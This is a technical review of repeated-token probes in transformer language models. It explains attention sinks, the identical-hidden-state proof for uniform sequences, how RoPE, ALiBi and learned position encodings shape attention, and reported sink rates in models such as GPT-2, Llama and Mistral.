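# Repeated-token probes of transformer attention: what uniform and distinct-token sequences reveal

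## The probe sequences and the parts of a transformer they test

A repeated-token probe is an artificial input for studying a language model's attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier words to later ones. The simplest probe is one token, say the word "home", repeated 64 times. This input has no grammar or meaning, and every position holds the same content, so any difference in how the model treats two positions must come from where they stand in the sequence. Researchers record how much attention each position gives to the others and how the internal vectors change from layer to layer, then compare the results with those from sequences in which some or all of the tokens differ.

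On ordinary text, large language models direct much of their attention to the first token, almost regardless of what that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) looked for the sink in sequences of 64 identical tokens. They used the usual measure, the fraction of a model's attention heads that strongly favour the first position, and it was 0.0000 in both of the models they tested from Meta's Llama family. When they made one token different, at the first, second or third position, the fraction rose to between 0.68 and 0.80, which is several hundred heads.

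### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3's has 128,256. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. Each layer of the model then updates the vector at every position, which is called the hidden state.

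Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe the arrangement in Llama, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. The feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to what is already there:

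$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)\big)$$

Here $H_i$ contains the hidden states of all positions entering block $i$, $F_i$ is the block's own computation, and RMSNorm rescales each vector to a standard length. The hidden state after any block is therefore the original embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. This will be important for sinks because if an early block adds a very large number to the stream, the number stays there until a later block adds its negative.

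The MLP projects the vector at each position into a wider one, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back to the original width. The entries of the wider vector are the MLP's neurons. The MLP applies the same computation at every position without using other positions, so two positions with equal inputs get equal outputs.

### Attention

An attention block contains a number of heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised hidden state at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is a score for how well the two match, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares:

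$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the shares $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights. Each position's weights are positive and sum to one. If position 3 has scaled scores of 3, 0 and 0 for the three positions it can attend to, its weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Adding the same amount to all three scores would not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

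The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because of the causal mask. A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the mask as a matrix that the model adds to the scores before the softmax. Its entries are zero for $j \le i$ and minus infinity for every later position, which makes the later weights exactly zero. The first position can attend only to itself, so $\alpha_{11} = 1$ in every head of every layer, for any input. Kiya and colleagues call this state self-concentration.

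The head's output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the value vectors:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

A final learned matrix maps $z_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, where the contributions of all the heads are added. Elhage and colleagues separate two functions of a head. Its queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, and its values and output matrix determine what information it moves. An attention map shows only the weights, so it covers only the first function. A head can spread its weights over many positions and still output a single value vector if all the vectors it averages are equal. Such an output is an unmixed value (Kiya and colleagues call this "Value-non-mixing"). The first position always has one, since its average contains a single term.

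### How a model represents order

Apart from the mask, nothing in these formulas depends on the order of the tokens. Most models therefore add a position encoding. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, sort the common ones into those that change the input vectors and those that change the attention scores. Four of them recur in work with repeated tokens:

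- No encoding (NoPE): the model gets the bare embeddings, and only the causal mask separates early positions from late ones.
- Learned encoding: training produces one vector for each position, and the model adds it to the embedding of whatever token stands there. GPT-2 works this way.
- ALiBi: each score loses an amount $m(i-j)$ that grows with distance, where the slope $m$ is fixed for each head (1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256 in a layer of eight heads).
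- RoPE, or rotary encoding: the model rotates each query and key through angles proportional to its position, so that the score depends on the two vectors and on the distance between them. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia models use it.

The older absolute encoding adds fixed sine and cosine values to the embeddings, so it behaves like the learned absolute encoding. T5's relative encoding adds a distance term to the attention scores, as ALiBi does.

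When a uniform input repeats "home" 64 times, the first layer receives 64 different vectors if the model uses learned or absolute position vectors. It receives 64 copies of one vector if the model uses ALiBi, relative encoding, RoPE or no position encoding.

### Sinks, massive activations and the sink rate

The term "attention sink" dates from 2023. In MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Guangxuan Xiao describes finding, as an intern at Meta, that models such as Llama 2 directed large amounts of attention to the first tokens of a text, even when these were a start marker or a word like "the". Xiao took the name from graph theory, where a sink is a node with no outgoing connections. The most common explanation for sinks, which Xiao also gives, is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the context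 is relevant to it.

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that the token must also carry little information, since otherwise the head may be attending to something useful. The sink is usually the first position, where many models place a special start token (BOS, for "beginning of sequence"). A sink there could be due to either the position or the start token, so Kiya and colleagues left the start token out of their repeated-token sequences.

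A massive activation is an extremely large entry in a hidden state. Sun and colleagues describe these entries as several orders of magnitude larger than typical values, and as appearing only in the intermediate layers, in a few channels (coordinates of the vector) and at a few positions. They usually occur at the same positions as sinks, but an experimenter has to measure the two separately because a sink is a pattern in the attention weights and a massive activation is a value in the residual stream.

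For sinks the usual measure comes from Gu and colleagues. They first average the attention that position $k$ receives, in head $h$ of layer $l$, from every position able to see it:

$$\bar{\alpha}_k^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} \alpha_{ik}^{\,l,h}$$

They then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \bar{\alpha}_k^{\,l,h} > \epsilon}{LH}$$

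$T$ is the sequence length, $L$ the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each layer, so the model has $LH$ heads. The result is the sink rate (Sun and colleagues call it the sink ratio). Gu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict but not too sensitive to sequence length, and they advise holding $T$ fixed, for instance at 64. Kiya and colleagues follow them in both choices.

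Llama-2-7b has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a sink rate of 0.80 means that roughly 820 of its 1,024 heads give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In a 64-token sequence, a head that spread its attention evenly over every position available to it would give the first position an average of about 0.07, far below the threshold. A sink rate of zero means only that no head's average passed 0.3, so the first position can still receive plenty of attention.

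Other definitions of a sink can give very different results on short probes. Su and colleagues count a position as a sink when the total attention it receives is more than $\tau$ times the mean total over all positions, with $\tau$ sometimes as high as 1,000. The weights each position assigns sum to one, so that mean is always exactly 1, and no position in a sequence of 64 can receive more than 64. A 64-token probe therefore cannot register a sink when $\tau$ is 1,000.

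### Four kinds of sequence

The probes in this literature fall into four groups, according to how many of the tokens differ and in what order they come.

| Sequence | Example | Held constant | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A A A A A A | The token at every position | Position alone, and with it the number of earlier positions the mask leaves open |
| Single-distinct-token | B A A A A A, A B A A A A or A A B A A A | Every token except one | Where the odd token stands, and so which positions have only copies of themselves behind them |
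| All-distinct | K D R F W M | The absence of grammar and meaning | The token at every position, together with position |
| Repeated block | A B C D A B C D | The tokens and their order within each block | Whether the current token has occurred before, and what followed it |

The rows overlap. A uniform sequence that begins with a start token is a single-distinct-token sequence whose distinct token comes first. Two experimenters who both report on "repeated tokens" may therefore have run different probes if one let the tokenizer add its start token and the other did not.

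The word "distinct" is also used in two ways. For Kiya and colleagues, a sequence "with a distinct token" is uniform except for one token. Other work compares repeated tokens with lists in which every item is different. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), for example, compares prompts that contain 3 to 15 copies of a token with prompts that contain 3 to 13 unique words. A finding about the first kind of sequence does not carry over to the second, because most positions in A B A A A A have an earlier copy of their own token, while no position in K D R F W M does.

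The repeated block is the oldest of the four. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues showed a small model a random sequence three times over as a hard test for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, because random tokens rule out heads that merely attend to plausible next words. The method has changed little since. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) calls it "the standard random-token probe" and uses 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each shown twice. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) adds a version that shuffles the second copy, so that every token recurs in a different order.

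Uniform and all-distinct sequences were first used to study sinks in 2024, when Gu and colleagues computed their sink rate on a single repeated token and on random tokens, as well as on natural text. In the same year Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, used long runs of the digit 1 with one 0 at the beginning or the end. These have the form of single-distinct-token sequences, but the experiment tested whether a model could copy the 0 correctly and did not involve sinks. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, put a run of one token after an ordinary prefix and connected the result with sinks. In September 2026, Kiya and colleagues took the uniform sequence and the sink rate from Gu and colleagues and added an odd token at a position they could choose.

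## Why identical tokens stay identical through every layer

A uniform sequence enters the first layer as many copies of one vector, unless the model adds position vectors to its input. Gu and colleagues prove that these copies remain equal after every layer. Their proof relies on the facts that the attention weights at each position sum to one and that encodings such as RoPE and ALiBi change the scores but not the values.

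### The proof, one layer at a time

Suppose that every position enters a layer with the same hidden state. In the first layer this is the token's embedding. The normalisation and the value matrix work on each position separately and in the same way, so within a head every position has the same value vector $v$. The head's output at position $t$ is then

$$z_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\Big) v = v$$

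Where a head attends affects its output only if the value vectors differ. If three positions all have the value vector (1, 2), attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an output of (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1) × (1, 2) = (1, 2). Reversing the weights gives the same result. If the values are instead (1, 2), (3, 0) and (−1, 4), the original weights give (1.2, 1.8) and the reversed weights give (0, 3).

The output matrix, the residual addition and the MLP cannot separate the positions either, since they too treat every position alike. Leaving out the position index, which no longer matters, the whole layer is

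$$a = h^{l-1} + \big[v^{l,1}, \dots, v^{l,H}\big] W_O^l, \qquad h^l = a + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(a)\big)$$

Here $v^{l,1}$ to $v^{l,H}$ are the value vectors of the layer's $H$ heads, each computed from $h^{l-1}$, and $W_O^l$ is the output matrix. Every position therefore has the same hidden state $h^l$ after the layer. The same argument applies to the next layer, so by induction $h_1^l = h_2^l = \dots = h_T^l$ at every layer $l$.

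Queries and keys do not appear in these equations, so replacing every head's query and key matrices with random numbers would not change the hidden states on a uniform sequence. Sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to the most recent tokens, would not change them either, because the weights within the window still sum to one.

The argument is older than the work on sinks. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) uses it to show that models with only the causal mask cannot tell whether a run of the letter "a" has even length.

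An approximate version of this result holds for models without position encoding. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) measures how far any hidden state lies from the average of the states up to a given position. If this spread is small enough at the input, the paper's theorem gives bounds at every layer, whose constants depend on the number of layers and heads but not on the sequence length. Tokens that start nearly identical therefore stay nearly identical, even in a very long sequence. The theorem guarantees only that some threshold for the initial spread exists, and two different words may well be too far apart to meet it.

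### Attention can vary while its output does not

The proof allows the attention weights to differ. In a model without position encoding, position 3 of a uniform sequence gives each available position a weight of 1/3, while position 30 gives each a weight of 1/30. RoPE and ALiBi produce more varied patterns. But every pattern returns the same vector, so the differences in an attention map of this input don't affect anything the model computes later.

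Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show that attention patterns in RoPE models depend on absolute position in ordinary text, although RoPE encodes only distances. They trace part of the effect to the causal mask, which determines how many positions contribute to the softmax denominator, and the rest to the residual stream, where later positions attend to the hidden state of the first token. In a uniform sequence, the denominator still changes from position to position, but the hidden states entering each layer are identical at every position.

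Ruscio and colleagues also describe the first position as a closed system, whose hidden states depend only on its own token. The model would compute the same states if that token were the entire input. In a uniform sequence, every other position has the same states as the first, so the model's result for "home" repeated 64 times is 64 copies of its result for a single "home".

In many models, the first position acquires massive activations in the early layers, whatever the token. If this happens in a uniform sequence, every other position must acquire them too, because the positions stay identical. Kiya and colleagues observed this in layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, where massive activations appeared at all positions of a uniform sequence while the attention weights were spread out.

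Gu and colleagues use the result to explain why the sink disappears on repeated tokens in Llama and Mistral models. A sink needs one position whose key stands out from the others, but here every position has the hidden state that normally sets the first one apart. The hidden states show that the process behind sinks took place at every position, although the attention weights alone might suggest that it had not happened at all.

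### Why RoPE and ALiBi do not break the proof

ALiBi and RoPE both change the weights $\alpha_{tj}$, but neither changes the values or the sum of the weights. For example, in an ALiBi head with slope 1/2, the third position of a uniform sequence assigns weights of about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. If all three value vectors are (1, 2), the output is still (1, 2).

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, give this as the reason RoPE behaves much like no positional encoding on a run of identical tokens. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, make the more general point that most relative encodings are applied inside a softmax, whose output rows always sum to one, and that this limits how much positional information the network can capture. They designed a different attention module to remove the restriction.

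### Position vectors added to the input

The proof fails at its first step if the model adds position vectors to the embeddings, as GPT-2 does. The values then differ in the first layer, so their average depends on the attention weights. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that GPT2-XL kept a sink rate of 62% on repeated tokens.

### A start token or prefix

Now put a start token with value $u$ before the copies. If a head gives equal scores to everything, its output at the $n$-th copy is

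$$z = \frac{u + n v}{n+1}$$

With $u$ = (3, 0) and $v$ = (1, 2), the first copy gets (2, 1), the second about (1.67, 1.33) and the third (1.5, 1.5). The copies therefore leave the first layer with different hidden states. The differences shrink as the run grows, and Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy's state approaches that of a single token with no prefix.

This exception explains why *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) can prove that a model with no position encoding can recover every token's absolute position in its first layer, even though the identical-states proof rules this out for uniform sequences. The 2023 proof relies on a start token. Suppose a head attends equally to all available positions, and its value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. It outputs $1/t$ at position $t$, which the MLP can convert into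 $t$. Without the start token, the head would output the same number at every position of a uniform sequence.

Without a start token, a transformer can still identify the first position if the first two tokens differ. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) does this by comparing each token with the running average of the tokens so far. The two are equal at position 1 but differ at every later position, because the average then includes at least two different tokens. The paper uses this signal to build a nine-layer model that checks whether brackets are correctly nested, provided the string's first two characters differ. On a uniform sequence, the running average equals the current token everywhere, so the comparison cannot identify the first position.

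### An extra term in the softmax denominator

Some attention designs add a term to the denominator of the softmax that has no value vector attached. The weights on the real tokens then sum to less than one. Let every real token have the scaled score $s$ and let the extra term be $e^b$. Each of the $t$ available positions gets a weight of $e^s/(t e^s + e^b)$, so the head's output is

$$z_t = \sum_{j \le t} \frac{e^s}{t e^s + e^b}\, v = \frac{t e^s}{t e^s + e^b}\, v$$

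The output has the same direction at every position, but its length depends on $t$. If $s = b$, the factor is $t/(t+1)$, so a value of (1, 2) becomes (0.5, 1) at the first position, about (0.67, 1.33) at the second and (0.75, 1.5) at the third. The output approaches $v$ as $t$ grows, and the steps quickly become small. The factor grows by only 0.00024 between positions 63 and 64. With RoPE or ALiBi, the scores vary with distance, so a sum of $t$ exponentials replaces $t e^s$. Each new position adds a positive term to this sum, so the factor still increases with $t$.

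Gu and colleagues trained small models with such a term, in the form of an extra learned key whose value is fixed at zero. About 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and none had one on the first token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a learned term of this kind in each head. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports testing the gpt-oss design and leaving it out of the final recipe, because it added parameters and complexity and the first token remained a sink in several heads. Whether the proof holds exactly for a recent model therefore depends on the model's attention formula.

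*StableMask* (2024) obtains a similar effect by changing the causal mask. It gives scores to the future positions that the mask would normally exclude, so part of the attention goes to positions that contribute no value. The share left for the real tokens depends on position, and the paper proves that the first layer can use this to recover absolute positions without a start token.

The proof fails more severely when attention weights are not normalised at all. If each weight is a sigmoid of its own score, $t$ identical tokens with equal scores give $t$ times the output of one, so the output grows in proportion to position.

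### Three copies and thirty

Equal hidden states also produce equal predictions. Without a prefix, added position vectors or an extra softmax term, a model's next-token probabilities don't depend on how many copies of a token it has received, so they are the same after three copies of "home" as after thirty.

Attention computes an average, whereas counting needs a sum. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) points out that an attention layer without position information gives the same output for a sequence as for that sequence written twice, because duplicating every item leaves the average unchanged. Barbero and colleagues give the example of the digit strings 10 and 1100, which a model without position encodings or a causal mask represents identically because its representation depends only on the ratio of ones to zeros. Ratios are still useful for some tasks. *On the Turing Completeness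 of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that a transformer without position encoding can recognise strings with more a's than b's.

A causal mask can help with mixed strings because the proportions of the tokens change along the sequence. In the string 1100, the first position can attend only to a single one, while the third can attend to two ones and a zero. In a uniform sequence, the repeated token makes up 100% of the visible tokens at every position, so the mask adds no information.

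Chang and Bisk tested this by training small transformers to count. The model received a run of 50 a's and had to output the count so far at each one. Models with learned or sine position vectors reached 100% accuracy. Models with RoPE or no position encoding reached only 2.0% even in the best of five training runs, whether they had two layers or four. The proof predicts this score because a model that gives the same answer at all 50 positions is right exactly once.

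Position vectors make counting possible, but models do not always learn to count in training. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* reports tests on even-length runs of "a", using models without residual connections. With the causal mask alone, the models got 0% of the sequences right. Standard sine vectors raised this only to 1.3%. Learned vectors gave 100% at the lengths used in training and 0% at greater lengths, while a vector that alternated between two values gave 100% at both.

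In another of Chang and Bisk's tasks, a number placed before the a's set where the model should start counting. This made the first token different from the rest, and models with RoPE or no position encoding reached 100% accuracy at the lengths they had trained on, even with a single layer. Chang and Bisk also trained one-layer models to identify the first token of a sequence. Without position encoding, the model failed when all the tokens were identical but succeeded on shuffled sequences of ten different tokens.

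## What attention looks like when only position varies

In a uniform sequence, the hidden states are the same at every position, as the identical-states proof shows, but the attention weights can still differ. Within a head, every position has the same query and the same key, so only the position encoding can make the scores differ. ALiBi, relative encoding and RoPE all adjust scores according to the distance between two positions. An attention map of "home" repeated 64 times therefore shows the head's distance profile for that token, which is how its attention depends on distance alone.

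### Reading the profile off an attention map

Let $s(\delta)$ be the scaled score between a position and the one $\delta$ places earlier. Position $t$ can attend to distances from 0 (itself) to $t-1$ (the first position), and its weights are

$$\alpha_{t,\,t-\delta} = \frac{e^{s(\delta)}}{\sum_{n=0}^{t-1} e^{s(n)}}$$

The numerator does not depend on $t$. Each new row of the map adds one term to the sum, which shrinks the other weights by a common factor. Dividing one weight by another in the same row removes the sum and recovers the scores, up to a constant:

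$$s(\delta) - s(0) = \ln \frac{\alpha_{t,\,t-\delta}}{\alpha_{t,\,t}}$$

Every row must give the same value for the same distance. This is a useful check on the experiment, because if the tokenizer has added a start token, the first column will not fit the curve from the rest of the map.

### What each encoding permits

Gu and colleagues derive these weights in four propositions, one for each type of encoding that doesn't change the input vectors. With no position encoding, all the scores are equal, so position $t$ gives every available position a weight of $1/t$, which is about 0.016 for the 64th position.

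ALiBi subtracts $m\delta$ from the score. The part that comes from the query and key is the same at every distance, so it cancels:

$$\alpha_{t,\,t-\delta} = \frac{e^{-m\delta}}{\sum_{n=0}^{t-1} e^{-mn}}$$

At the 64th position, a head with slope 1/2 puts 0.39 of its attention on that position and about $10^{-14}$ on the first. A head with slope 1/256 spreads its attention almost evenly, with 0.018 on the 64th position and 0.014 on the first. The first position is the most distant, so it gets less than an equal share at any slope, and an ALiBi head therefore cannot have a sink there on a uniform sequence.

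For T5's relative encoding, the formula is the same with a distance term $g(\delta)$ in place of $-m\delta$. The closed form is correct, but the step from it to "no attention sink" contains an error. Gu and colleagues define $g$ as a number that grows with distance, call it non-increasing in the proof, then conclude that the most distant tokens get the largest weights. Large weights on distant tokens would favour the first position in a short sequence. In T5 itself, that number is an index into a table of learned biases, so a head's attention may rise or fall with distance. A weaker result holds in either case, because all distances of 128 or more share one bias. At position 228, the first hundred positions therefore have equal weights, and none can exceed 0.01. A 64-token probe is too short to include those distances.

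RoPE gives only an upper bound. Let $\xi$ be the length of the query times the length of the key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Rotation changes the angle between the two vectors but not their lengths, so every score lies between $-\xi$ and $\xi$. A position does best if its own score is $\xi$ and all the others are $-\xi$, which gives

$$\alpha_{t,i} \le \frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1}$$

The bound slowly approaches zero as the sequence grows. At the 64th position it is about 0.10 for $\xi = 1$, 0.46 for $\xi = 2$ and 0.997 for $\xi = 5$, so it rules out a strong sink in a 64-token probe only for heads with small scores.

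### A RoPE head with one frequency

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair at its own speed. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on compressing the memory of long conversations, writes the score as a sum over these pairs. With constant queries and keys, it becomes

$$s(\delta) = \sum_f A_f \cos(\omega_f \delta + \varphi_f)$$

The speed $\omega_f$ is part of the model's design. The amplitude $A_f$ comes from the lengths of the query and key in pair $f$, and the phase $\varphi_f$ is the angle between them before any rotation.

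For example, a head with a single pair that turns one radian per position, with amplitude 2 and phase 0, has scores $s(\delta) = 2\cos\delta$. The scores at distances 0 to 3 are 2.00, 1.08, −0.83 and −1.98. The fourth position's attention weights are therefore about 0.68 on itself and 0.27, 0.04 and 0.01 on the positions before it, nearest first.

The preference for recent tokens seen so far holds only at short distances, because the cosine rises again and the score reaches 1.92 at distance 6. The seventh position therefore gives the first position a weight of 0.35, almost as much as the 0.37 it gives itself. From the tenth position, the first is at distance 9, where the score is −1.82, and its weight is below 0.01. The first position's weight rises and falls with distance, whereas a sink would keep its share of attention from every later position.

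Changing the phase moves the attention peak. With $s(\delta) = 2\cos(\delta - 2)$, the fourth position puts 0.54 of its attention on the token two places back and 0.03 on itself. In a real head, the score is a sum over many coordinate pairs. With 128 coordinates and RoPE's original settings, the pairs' rotation speeds range from 1 radian per position down to about 0.0001, so the slowest pairs hardly turn within 64 tokens.

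*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) argues that RoPE does not necessarily make attention decay with distance, despite its reputation for doing so. Scores do show some decay when the query and key are both vectors of ones, which point the same way before rotation, but when both are random Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance. *LLM Biases* (2026) similarly concludes that RoPE can favour one of two identical keys at different distances, but not necessarily the more recent or the earlier one. The choice of RoPE alone therefore does not determine the shape of a head's profile on a uniform sequence, so the profile must be measured.

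### Sink rates on natural, random and repeated input

The table gives the sink rates that Gu and colleagues measured on three kinds of input, as percentages of heads.

| Model | Position encoding | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Learned vectors | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral-7B | RoPE | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA2-7B | RoPE | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
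| LLaMA3-8B | RoPE | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

On random tokens, the sink rate fell by only 2 points in LLaMA2-7B and 8 in LLaMA3-8B. It fell by 22 points in Mistral-7B, so content matters more there, but three quarters of its heads still had a sink. Repetition removed the sink from all three RoPE models.

The bound for RoPE does not guarantee these zeros. A sink on a uniform sequence would need a profile that keeps rising with distance, so that every query gives its highest score to the first position, which is always the farthest away. RoPE can produce such a profile over 64 tokens. A pair of dimensions that turns 0.05 radians per position completes half a turn in about 63 steps, and with a suitable phase its score rises throughout. If the query and key have large enough norms, this produces a sink. The measured zeros show that no head in these models had a profile this steep for the tokens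 in the sample.

This is evidence against the account in *TriAttention*, which identifies attention sinks with heads whose distance curve peaks far away. If a preference for distance were enough to produce a sink, some of those heads should also favour the first position on repeated tokens. Kiya and colleagues found that giving the first key a random RoPE index hardly weakens the sink on ordinary text, which is further evidence against this account.

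Gu and colleagues also trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters apart from the embeddings, and varied only the encoding. All of them developed a sink on ordinary text:

- No encoding: 20.35%
- Fixed sine and cosine vectors: 32.73%
- Learned vectors: 33.13%
- Relative encoding: 35.53%, in a model that trained poorly
- ALiBi: 20.78%
- RoPE: 18.18%

The attention formulas for models with no position encoding and models with ALiBi rule out a first-position sink on a uniform sequence, so the sinks these models have on text must depend on differences between tokens. The causal mask can turn those into differences between positions. Position vectors added to the input can also produce a sink, as they do in GPT-2.

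### The first position vector in GPT-2

Gu and colleagues tested whether GPT2-XL's attention sink depends on the first of its learned position vectors. Using repeated tokens, they replaced that vector with the one for a later position $t$ in one experiment and swapped the two in another. With the position vectors unchanged, the sink rate at the first position was 62.28%.

| Later position $t$ | First position after replacement (%) | First position after swap (%) | Position $t$ after swap (%) |
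|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.44 | 57.63 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 3.73 | 54.48 |
| 15 | 7.73 | 6.78 | 52.81 |
| 20 | 10.63 | 8.95 | 51.70 |
| 25 | 10.97 | 9.42 | 51.13 |

After the swap, most of the sink moved with the vector. The token that received it was an exact copy of all the others, and the causal mask still allowed it to attend to earlier positions. In this model, then, a sink requires the vector that training assigned to the first position, but it can form at a later position. However, the first position keeps a sink in about a tenth of heads when it gets a vector from position 20 or 25.

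Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how the vector has this effect in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They used 300 40-token samples of prose, mathematics and code, and measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each sample to the first position, in layers 4 to 11. The baseline was 0.563. It fell to 0.017 when they replaced the first position vector with the second, but was 0.561 when they set the first token's embedding to zero and kept its position vector. So the result from repeated tokens also holds on ordinary input.

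The first layer's MLP turns the first position vector into one with extremely large entries in three coordinates, and the key matrices in later layers respond strongly to those coordinates. GPT-2 also adds a learned bias to every query, and this bias aligns with the first position's key. Because the bias is the same for every query, it raises the first position's score from all of them. Attention to the first position fell to 0.251 when the query bias was removed, and to 0.367 when the key weights for the three coordinates were zeroed. Zeroing the key weights for three random coordinates had no effect.

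Ran-Milo and colleagues also swapped position signals after the first MLP. Swapping the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 reduced the attention to 0.035, but swapping the raw position vectors at that point left it at 0.557. Gu and colleagues' swap worked because they made it at the input, before the MLP processed the vectors.

Llama models have no learned position vectors, and most versions have no query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that attention sinks form through different circuits in different architectures. The repeated-token results support this conclusion, because a circuit that starts from a position vector can form a sink when all tokens are identical, while one that starts from differences between tokens cannot.

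### Five models on "the the the"

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song et al., 2026) compared attention maps for natural text and for repeated tokens such as "the the the" in five models. With repeated tokens, the attention sink remained in GPT-2 but disappeared in Llama 2 (RoPE) and Bloom (ALiBi), where attention spread evenly apart from a gradual decay with distance. The ALiBi formula requires this pattern in Bloom, but RoPE permits other shapes, so the decay in Llama 2 is an observation about that model.

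Transformer-XL, an older model with a relative position encoding, had no first-token sink even on natural text, where its sinks were at punctuation marks and other special tokens. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which the model processes text in blocks and carries information from one block to the next. A string of "the" contains no punctuation where such a sink could form.

GPT-OSS uses RoPE but still had an attention sink on repeated tokens. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned term in the model's softmax denominator, which makes the attention output at each copy depend on its position. The effect is largest at the start of the sequence, so the first copy's hidden state after the layer differs from most of the others, and later layers can give it a distinctive key.

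The explanation fits the algebra, but attention maps do not show how many heads keep the sink or whether it would disappear without the extra term. The term allows a first-position sink on identical tokens but does not guarantee one, since Gu and colleagues' small models with a similar term had no first-token sink even on ordinary text.

Fu and colleagues also designed a model that adds a learned bias for each distance to the RoPE score, so part of its distance profile is visible in the parameters. In the first layers the bias falls almost linearly with distance, as in ALiBi. In layers 2 to 10 the decline is about half as large. In the upper layers the bias is positive for the nearest tokens, drops below zero within about ten positions, and returns to zero by about a hundred, so training did not produce a simple preference for recent tokens in every layer.

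### One token's profile and another's

With ALiBi, relative position biases or no position encoding, the repeated token adds the same amount to every attention score. The softmax cancels this constant, so every token gives the same attention profile. With RoPE, the score is a sum of cosines that vary with the distance between positions, and the token's query and key set their amplitudes and phases. The same head can therefore have one profile for "home" and another for "the", so a researcher who wants to describe the head has to average over many tokens.

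Averaging a head's attention weights over tokens can also mislead. If the head gives two distances weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for one token, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another, the average is 0.5 for each distance, which matches neither token. The spread between tokens is therefore as important as the mean.

For some heads the spread should be small. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that give, on average, at least a tenth of their attention to the token a fixed number of places back (from 0 to 4). They found such heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using long documents, then tested them on 500 sequences of 6,000 random tokens. Most heads kept more than half of their original average attention at the same distance, and for many it increased. In these heads, the queries or the keys (before rotation) are nearly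 the same for every token, so RoPE largely determines the attention pattern and one token's profile is a good predictor of another's. The queries and keys of other heads vary in many more directions.

*TriAttention* reports a more general pattern in Qwen3-8B, where about 90% of heads have queries and keys that cluster tightly around a fixed average. The figures are almost the same for mathematics, code and chat. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because queries and keys in a tight cluster can still vary slightly in many directions. *TriAttention* then used the average query and key to predict each head's scores from distance alone. The mean correlation with the actual scores was above 0.5 in each of three models, and 0.72 for the first head of Qwen3-8B. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance, so in a typical head much of the variation comes from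 content.

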